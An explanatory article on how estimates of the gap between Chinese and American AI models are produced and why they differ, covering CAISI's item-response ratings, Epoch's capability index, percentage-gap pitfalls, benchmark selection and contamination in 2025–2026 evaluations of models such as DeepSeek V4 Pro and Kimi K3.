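# How accurately China's AI capability is estimated in threat assessments

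## What is being estimated, and by whom

Estimates of China's AI capability describe how close Chinese developers have come to the best American AI systems. Government testing units, research institutes, financial analysts and the developers themselves publish these estimates, most often as a lag in months. Officials and company heads cite the figures when they argue about export controls or about whether the United States should slow its AI development.

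Estimates of how far Chinese AI trailed American AI varied widely in 2026. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In DeepSeek's own tests, the same model matched American models that were about two months old. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated an average lag of four months between January and late May for the best models that anyone can download, a category in which Chinese developers lead. By 17 July the gap had disappeared, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.

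Some of that spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Kimi K3 came out about three months after DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Epoch compared downloadable models with closed ones, not China with the United States. But the two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are for the same model at the same time, and they differ by a factor of four.

### Terms

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date, though most estimators count only publicly released models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to produce a model, counted in floating-point operations. Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from January 2026, is 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about eleven times as large, at 6.6 × 10^25, but Epoch marks that figure as speculative.

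Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Epoch AI noted in a separate comparison of the two countries that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the frontier American ones are closed. Writers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States.

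A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leading country's models reached the level of the follower's best model today. Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score on each day and counts the time since the leading American model last scored the same or worse. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it cannot be measured from past scores.

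The two lags are equal only if the follower moves from its current score to the leader's as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader gains 12 points a year on some index and the follower is 6 points behind, so the backward-looking lag is six months. A follower that also gains 12 points a year will reach the leader's current score in six months, but one that gains 8 points a year will need nine.

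It is easy to treat a measured lag as a forecast. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the presenter reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. She then tells listeners to expect whatever worries them about today's most powerful American AI from China "about six months later". Her prediction, unlike the measurement, assumes that Chinese laboratories will keep up their pace.

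A threat assessment is an official judgement of what a rival can do, what it intends and how soon it could cause harm. A lag measured in months helps an analyst judge what the rival can do, but not what it intends. Intelligence agencies also give timelines in months, which can be confused with a lag. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: "The timeline is not years, it is months." That warning is about how soon something will happen, whereas CAISI's eight months is an estimate of how far China is behind.

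### Four meanings of "capability"

The narrowest meaning of "China's AI capability" is the best model that a Chinese company has released. The published estimates measure released models, which anyone with access can benchmark. CAISI compares each country's most capable publicly released models. Epoch includes only models with enough public benchmark results to be scored.

A laboratory's best unreleased model may be well ahead of anything its customers can use. Epoch gives this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low, since the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data table lists a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, the AI co-mathematician, as "unreleased" and gives it no score. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology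 and policy, adds two months to the American lead on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The article presents the two months as a personal estimate.

Another quantity to estimate is the capacity to train the next model, which depends on chips, researchers, data and electricity. The ChinaTalk article puts the computing power of the top American laboratories at roughly 16 times that of the Chinese ones. Training capacity can change without affecting the benchmark scores of models already released. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had delayed its planned releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

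Inputs alone, however, are a poor guide. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which commentators often count as an advantage in AI. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry consumes almost two-thirds of that electricity, and that a country short of advanced chips cannot turn spare power into usable computation. Qian adds that Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

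"Capability" can also mean the ability to use AI across an economy or in the armed forces. A country can do this well without the world's best models. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi as widely deployed in Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices. However, according to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

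A more capable model can also be less widely adopted. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, but a month later it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. The nine benchmarks that CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A military planner could learn something from the hacking scores, but none of the benchmarks measured what the Chinese army has adopted.

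### The estimators

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the most explicit mandate of any estimator. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists its tasks under America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration issued in July 2025. CAISI is to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. It is also to assess how capable US and rival systems are, how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether relying on a rival's AI exposes users to security vulnerabilities or hostile foreign influence.

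The same announcement calls CAISI a key element in NIST's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's measurements deserve some scrutiny because it is part of a department with that aim. In its favour, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own reported scores to check that it was running the model properly.

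The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and does not estimate an overall capability gap. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly examined how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They compared it with closed American models that had their safeguards switched off, unlike the versions available to the public.

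Intelligence and security agencies publish less, and they seldom give a score. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Chinese officials also assess American AI. In the same month Chen Yixin, head of China's state security ministry, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and "weaponize" software vulnerabilities.

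Epoch AI chooses its own questions. Its main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score fitted to results from many benchmarks. It has also built a version that measures only hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that version to place GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

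Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI produces the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*, American and Chinese models trade the lead in the 2026 edition's performance rankings several times. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, in which every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

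Commercial index-makers rank models for people who buy AI services or invest in AI companies. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives that model 60 points on an index of nine tests. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November the best Chinese model on the firm's index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47. The top score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, not because Chinese models had become worse.

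Financial analysts base estimates on such rankings. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead at a record low of 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, with Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4. A percentage gap in test scores does not convert to a fixed number of months. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

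The developers report scores for their own models and choose the benchmarks, and a good result helps sell the product. Other estimators have causes to promote. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that put the lag at about 4.4 months. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The figure may still be right, and it is close to Epoch's.

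### The Chinese developers and their releases

Five companies recur in the estimates. DeepSeek is the start-up whose R1 model set off a one-day fall of almost $600 billion in Nvidia's market value. Moonshot AI, also a start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models, some of them developed with Tsinghua University. Alibaba, the technology giant, makes the Qwen models and offers some, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, which Bloomberg Intelligence regards as the front-runner among Chinese AI apps in making money.

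Rankings of Chinese models go out of date within weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times.

The latest estimates are as far apart as those of the spring. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open-weight models, measures how long before each one's release a closed model had already matched its score. By his count, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in early November 2026, was 64 days behind, and most open models have been two to six months behind at release. These figures come third-hand from HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), an online digest of a Japanese news report on his work. In late November, Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stop Chinese laboratories from training on their models' outputs.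 Because this is a forecast, both estimates could be correct.

| Date | Release or evaluation | Estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Many commentators conclude that China has caught up (80,000 Hours) |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI publishes its first evaluation of DeepSeek models | Best American model solves over 20% more software and hacking tasks (NIST) |
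| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 Thinking | Strongest Chinese model so far, still behind the leading American ones (CAISI) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek previews V4 | About eight months for V4 Pro; about two on DeepSeek's own data (CAISI) |
| 28 May 2026 | Epoch's five-month comparison of open and closed models ends | Four months on average, six under a stricter rule (Epoch AI) |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | American lead "gone" (Axios); significantly below the best American models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI) |
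| August–September 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3, DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash | Six to seven months at hacking for GLM-5.3 (Barry); 3% on LiveBench for V4.1 Flash (The Business Times) |
| November–December 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release (HeadTopics); a possible nine months in future (Tom's Hardware) |

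## Turning test scores into a gap in months

Most estimates in months come from the same calculation. An evaluator gives a set of models the same tasks and records which model solved which task. The evaluator then uses a statistical fit to turn the results into one ability score per model, plots the scores against the models' release dates, and draws a line through each country's best models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is how many months later the Chinese line reaches a given score than the American one.

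### From answers to ratings

CAISI uses a form of item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. An examiner starts out knowing neither how able the students are nor how hard the questions are, and IRT estimates both from the same answers. A question that only the best students solve is probably hard, and a student who solves many hard questions is probably able. For CAISI, the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. The formula is

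p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If ability equals difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model has a 50% chance. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

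The formula uses only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (δ), so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and a rating is meaningful only in comparison with another rating.

Because each model has a single θ, the formula gives a more able model a better chance at every kind of task. This is a simplification. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, although CAISI rates Opus 4.6 well above it. CAISI chose this version of IRT because it is simple and predicts results well. The method also works when results are missing. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of its hacking benchmark and used the fitted IRT model to estimate the rest.

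The estimated gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weights its five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. It used three mathematics tests but only one of abstract reasoning for V4 Pro, so the reasoning test counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, outscored V4 Pro by more than 30 percentage points on three of the nine tests and by seven points or fewer on the other six. Those three tests make up half of CAISI's weighting. If every test counted equally, they would make up a third, and V4 Pro would probably look closer to the frontier. But mathematics would then count three times as much as hacking, which is no easier to justify.

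CAISI reports ability as a rating similar to a chess rating. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, according to the joint UK AISI / CAISI report on Kimi K3. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 4. CAISI's May report uses "3x" for every 200 points, which is the same scale after rounding.

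In May 2026 CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The comparison goes as follows:

- The difference is 1260 − 800 = 460 points.
- The ratio of the odds is 10^(460/400) = 10^1.15, or about 14.
- On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, its odds are 4. V4 Pro's odds are 4/14, or about 0.28.
- Odds of 0.28 are a probability of 0.28/1.28, or about 22%.

The same 460 points look very different on easier and harder tasks.

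| GPT-5.5 solves the task | V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 88% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% |

The gap looks about as wide as it can on the 80% task, because both models nearly always succeed on very easy tasks and nearly always fail on very hard ones.

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, and the odds of test averages differ by much less. Suppose a test has two tasks, one that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time and one that it solves 50% of the time. If V4 Pro's odds are 14 times lower on each task, it would average about 47% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. The odds of those averages differ only by a factor of about three. CAISI's published scores follow this pattern. Excluding a mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%, the widest difference in odds on any CAISI test is about fivefold.

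### From ratings to months

For its chart, CAISI rated 35 models on 16 benchmarks and plotted the frontier models' ratings against their release dates. It then fitted a straight line to each country's models by least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 Pro was also about eight months behind when compared directly with an American model, as it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about that much earlier.

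The gap in points divided by the leader's monthly gain in points gives the gap in months. If 460 points correspond to eight months, the American frontier was gaining about 58 points a month. At that rate, the odds of solving a given task rise tenfold every seven months.

The gap in months depends on how fast the leader is improving as much as on the gap in points. If American models had improved half as fast, the same 460 points would have meant 16 months. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its own index, the ECI, rose by 6 points a year for older models and by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and first appeared in September 2024. A follower 7 points behind would be 14 months behind at the older speed and 6 at the newer one. So a lag in months can shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the gap in ability stays the same.

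The leader's line should include only frontier models. CAISI rates OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, at 749, close to V4 Pro's 800. GPT-5.4 mini came out in March 2026, five weeks before V4 Pro. Measuring the lag from the latest American model of similar ability would therefore give five weeks, which would reflect how OpenAI sizes its products rather than how far behind DeepSeek was.

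### How Epoch's index differs

The ECI starts from a model's overall score on each benchmark, whereas CAISI uses the results of individual tasks. The ECI gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α measures how quickly scores rise with capability, so a benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability more clearly than one with a shallow slope. CAISI's formula in effect gives every task the same slope.

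Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One ECI point therefore represents a much larger difference in capability than one point on CAISI's scale. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI, just below GPT-5, so Epoch AI and CAISI put it at about the same level despite using different formulas and largely different tests.

Estimates of the lag in months can still differ. GPT-5 led from 7 August 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro on 7 October. V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, 8.5 months after GPT-5's release and 6.5 months after GPT-5 lost the lead. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries counts from the loss of the lead. Epoch also treats models within one ECI point of each other as equal, and GPT-5 Pro scores 1.05 points more than V4 Pro. If GPT-5 Pro had scored 0.05 points less, Epoch would have counted it as equal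 too, and the lag would have been 5.2 months.

The longest lag that Epoch AI found with this rule was 14 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the lag grew by a day each day until then. Lags always grow this way between releases, so an average over all days is longer than the lag on release day. If a country releases a new best model every three months, the difference is about a month and a half. Sebastian Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the lag on release day, and for that reason alone it should be lower than an average.

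The comparison of open and closed models uses a different rule. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight ECI points. These figures look inconsistent, since gaining eight points at 14 points a year takes nearly seven months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. To get the eight points, Epoch subtracts the best open model's score from the best closed model's. To get the four months, it finds the latest frontier model that the open model has plausibly caught up with, by a lenient test. It resamples the benchmark results with replacement to make many alternative datasets, refits the index on each one, and counts the open model as caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The remaining discrepancy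 of a month or so is within the margin of error, because the 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months at that speed.

Under the 5% rule, noisier data produce a shorter lag, because the less certain the scores are, the easier it is for the open model to win in one dataset out of 20. A new model with few test results can therefore look closer to the frontier than it will once more results come in. Six months is the better estimate of the most likely lag, while four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

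The difference in rules also makes it risky to substitute one comparison for the other. For the period from January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag of open models at three months. Over nearly the same period, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months. Part of the difference is real, because the best open models were not always Chinese. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open model from July 2024, scores 129.0 on the ECI, while the best Chinese model of the time, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scores 125.3. The more lenient rule may account for some of the rest.

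### Four ways to measure Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good test of how much the definition of the lag matters. Shortly after the model's release in July 2026, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) measured its lag in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Laboratories release models at intervals, so a new Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Counting back to GPT-5.3 Codex gives a gap of 5.3 months, which is slightly too long because Kimi K3 is the better model. Counting back to GPT-5.4 Pro gives 4.4 months, which is too short because Kimi K3 has not reached that model's level.

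The analyst prefers to draw a trend line for each country and measure the distance between them, which gives a gap of 6.1 months. Trend lines are less sensitive to the timing of a single release, but they respond slowly if a country suddenly speeds up. scaling01 concedes that this could be unfair to Kimi K3, which may have started a faster trend. Later scores show little sign of one so far. Epoch AI scored three Chinese models from the four weeks after Kimi K3, and none did better than it.

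| Definition | Lag for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Back to the nearest American model above it | 4.4 months |
| Back to the nearest American model below it | 5.3 months |
| Distance between the two countries' trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Forecast: from the release of Claude Mythos Preview until China matches it | 11 months |

The 11-month gap is a forecast. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line to project that it would reach that model's level on 7 March 2027. The 90% range runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, or about nine to 14 months after the launch. This range treats Mythos Preview's score as known exactly. But the model had no ECI score at the time, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's version of the index and got 161, with a range from 158 to 166.

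The 11-month estimate also counts from the date Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. On the day Kimi K3 was released, about three months later, the same trend line would have put China a little under eight months from Mythos Preview's level. Both estimates give the same date for China reaching that level.

The forecast also depends on the choice of trend line. scaling01 found that Moonshot would reach 161 on its own trend line 8.6 months after April, and Z.ai would on its own after 8.8 months. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 without Mythos Preview, so more than a quarter of its apparent rate depends on one model with a converted score.

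The analyst's score for Kimi K3, 155.5, was preliminary. scaling01 first guessed 158.3 by converting the model's result on Artificial Analysis' index, then calculated 155.5 from the few benchmark results that Epoch and Moonshot had published. Epoch AI's own score, based on data from 1 September, is 157.3. This is still between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months doesn't change. But interpolating between those two models now gives a gap of 4.9 months instead of the analyst's 5.3.

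Kimi K3 was 5.1 months behind Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, which reached 157.3 around 10 February. The backward-looking estimates on this index therefore agree fairly well, ranging from four to six months. Using the same comparison with neighbouring models, scaling01 found a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' index, which leans towards different kinds of test.

### Why percentage gaps mislead

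Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index gives the best American model a lead of 2.7% on Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and a 400-point lead again means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The 2.7% lead was 39 points. Since 10^(39/400) is about 1.25, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

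The 2.7% comes from dividing the 39-point lead by a rating of a little over 1,400, but the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, it would predict the same votes, yet the American lead would be about 9%. The 56% would not change, so it is the better number to report. It is still a small lead, though it measures which answers people like and is weak evidence of how models compare on tasks that only the strongest can do.

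Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% compares LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. LiveBench scores do have a meaningful zero, so the percentage is well defined, but it is still easy to misread. If the scores are roughly the share of tasks each model solved, DeepSeek's model failed on 18.9% of them and Anthropic's on 16.6%. It would be equally accurate to say that DeepSeek's score was 3% lower or that its model failed 14% more often. Anthropic's model had about 1.2 times the odds of solving a task.

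The same gap was 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Some of this narrowing may be rapid catching up, but percentage gaps also shrink whenever both models approach the top of a test. In the table below, the leader always has twice the follower's odds of answering correctly.

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Percentage gap |
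|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% |

The gap falls from 33% to 5% although the follower's odds have not improved relative to the leader's. The ECI avoids this problem because it has no maximum score. On Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model was about seven points behind the best American one at the end of January 2026, eight points behind at the end of May and five points behind in mid-August. These figures, which predate DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash, show a modest narrowing, much smaller than the drop that the LiveBench percentages suggest.

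Percentages from different indexes aren't comparable either. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on Artificial Analysis' index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. That put the Chinese model 28% behind, less than two months after Bloomberg Intelligence published its figure of 3%. New American models had come out in between, but they are unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. The two indexes use different tests and scales.

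To turn any of these percentages into months, an analyst would need the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score on the same version of the same test.

### How uncertain the months are

CAISI gives GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro each a margin of 28 points either way, at 95% confidence. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the models is 460 points, give or take 40. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an 80% chance of solving, that puts V4 Pro's chance between 18% and 26%. At 58 points a month, the gap is eight months, give or take about three weeks. These margins mostly reflect the limited number of tasks. They do not cover CAISI's choice of tests or weights, which could easily move the result by more than three weeks.

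Estimates for models with fewer test results have wider margins of error. UK AISI / CAISI warn that the interval for Kimi K3's hacking score is wider than those of other models because the score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. On the ECI, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7. Comparing those two scores with the American frontier gives a lag of between just under four months and just over seven. The analyst's range of 4.4 to 5.3 months shows only which two releases Kimi K3 falls between, and doesn't account for the uncertainty in its score.

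The trend lines are fitted to few models. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models uses 13, because it includes only models that set a new record. The line fits well, but individual models scatter around it. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a new frontier model in mid-July 2026 was about eight points wide, or seven months of progress at the current rate.

Old scores can also change, because the index fits all models jointly and new results affect every score. Between Epoch AI's May and September tables, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 156.6 to 154.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7. Each change equals about two months of frontier progress. A developer can also update a model while keeping most of its name. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scores six points more than the April version that CAISI tested, so the claim that "V4 Pro is eight months behind" applies to the April version.

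The estimated gap also depends on what counts as a release. Epoch AI's table gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. On Epoch's current scores, the first Chinese model to beat o3 was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its publication. Similarly, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would lengthen the 11-month forecast to more than 12 months.

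## Why the choice of tests changes the answer

The choice of tests can change CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag by far more than its three-week margin of error. On six of CAISI's nine tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older. On the other three it was far behind. Using only the six tests would have given a lag of about two months, while using only the three would probably have given a lag of more than eight.

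### CAISI's scores, test by test

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
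| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

V4 Pro averages 88% on the first six tests and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. On the last three, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%.

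OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile as DeepSeek's model, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek trained its model to pass famous exams. GPT-5.4 mini is only two points behind Opus 4.6 on the first six tests, but 16 or 17 points behind on PortBench and the hacking test combined. The first six tests barely separate any of these models, with averages ranging from 85% for GPT-5.4 mini to 92% for GPT-5.5, although CAISI rates those two models more than 500 points apart.

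When scores are near the top of a test, odds allow a fairer comparison than percentages. Opus 4.6's advantage in odds varies too much between tests for easy tests to be the whole explanation. Its odds are about twice V4 Pro's on ARC-AGI-2 and nearly twice on PortBench and the hacking test, but only 1.3 times on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 times on GPQA-Diamond. V4 Pro has the better odds on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. Some of those leads are a point or two and could be luck, but the pattern suggests that the two models are good at different things.

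The hacking score is the weakest evidence in V4 Pro's column because part of it is estimated from the model's results on other tests.

### DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag

DeepSeek also published an estimate in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company places V4 Pro above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests and slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this it infers a trajectory that "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months".

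That sentence is only about reasoning. On agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, DeepSeek's internal tests put V4 Pro above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, five months before V4 Pro, so V4 Pro is more than five months behind Anthropic on those tests. CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's published scores, and DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest.

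*DeepSeek-V4* has results for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 tests, and the scores are close. V4 Pro wins eight and loses 13, but eight of the losses are by less than two points.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the three-to-six-month line as if it covered V4 as a whole, and treats it as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. The line itself is narrower, but this is a fair reading of the full report, given what DeepSeek says about agent tasks.

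Only GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified appear in both DeepSeek's comparison and CAISI's. CAISI contrasts the tests DeepSeek chose with PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test, which DeepSeek left out. DeepSeek's selection was favourable to V4 Pro, but it also left out four tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6: FrontierScience and CAISI's three mathematics contests.

CAISI's selection also has gaps. None of its nine tests measures work in Chinese, and Artificial Analysis describes its index as primarily English-language. In DeepSeek's comparison of everyday writing tasks in Chinese, V4 Pro won 62.7% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34.1%. On a test of factual knowledge in Chinese, V4 Pro scored 84.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.4%. These results matter little for judging how dangerous a model is, but they do matter for estimating how useful it will be to Chinese companies and ministries.

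### Four explanations for uneven scores

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them, so the model can score well by remembering answers. Evaluators guard against this with held-out tests, whose questions or answers they keep private. Contamination is one of four explanations for why a model does well on familiar tests and badly on others, and each leads to different predictions.

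| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Scores fall on new questions of the same kind and difficulty |
| Training aimed at well-known tests | Scores hold up on new questions in a familiar format, and fall in an unfamiliar one |
| Tests that are too easy | Strong models bunch together, and a gap opens on harder questions in the same subject |
| Real weakness | The model is behind on hard or unfamiliar tasks, whether or not the questions are public |

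Mathematics contests offer a check on contamination because organisers write new problems every year. CAISI's three contests date from 2024 and 2025, so their problems could have been in V4 Pro's training data. *DeepSeek-V4* also includes results for a contest from February 2026, two months before the model's release. V4 Pro scored 95.2% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 96.2%, whereas V4 Pro led by one to five points on the older contests. This change is consistent with mild contamination, but on a short contest it could also reflect one or two problems. A model that relied on memorised answers would have scored much lower than 95%, unless DeepSeek trained it on the February problems in the weeks before release.

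There is better evidence that the tests are too easy. DeepSeek also ran Apex, a much harder set of mathematics problems, on which V4 Pro solved 38.3%, GPT-5.4 54.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.9%. The same three models scored within three points of one another on the February contest. CAISI's mathematics tests are therefore probably too easy to show a real gap between V4 Pro and the best American models of the time. Opus 4.6 solved only 34.5% of the Apex problems, so the tests do not hide a lead over V4 Pro in its case.

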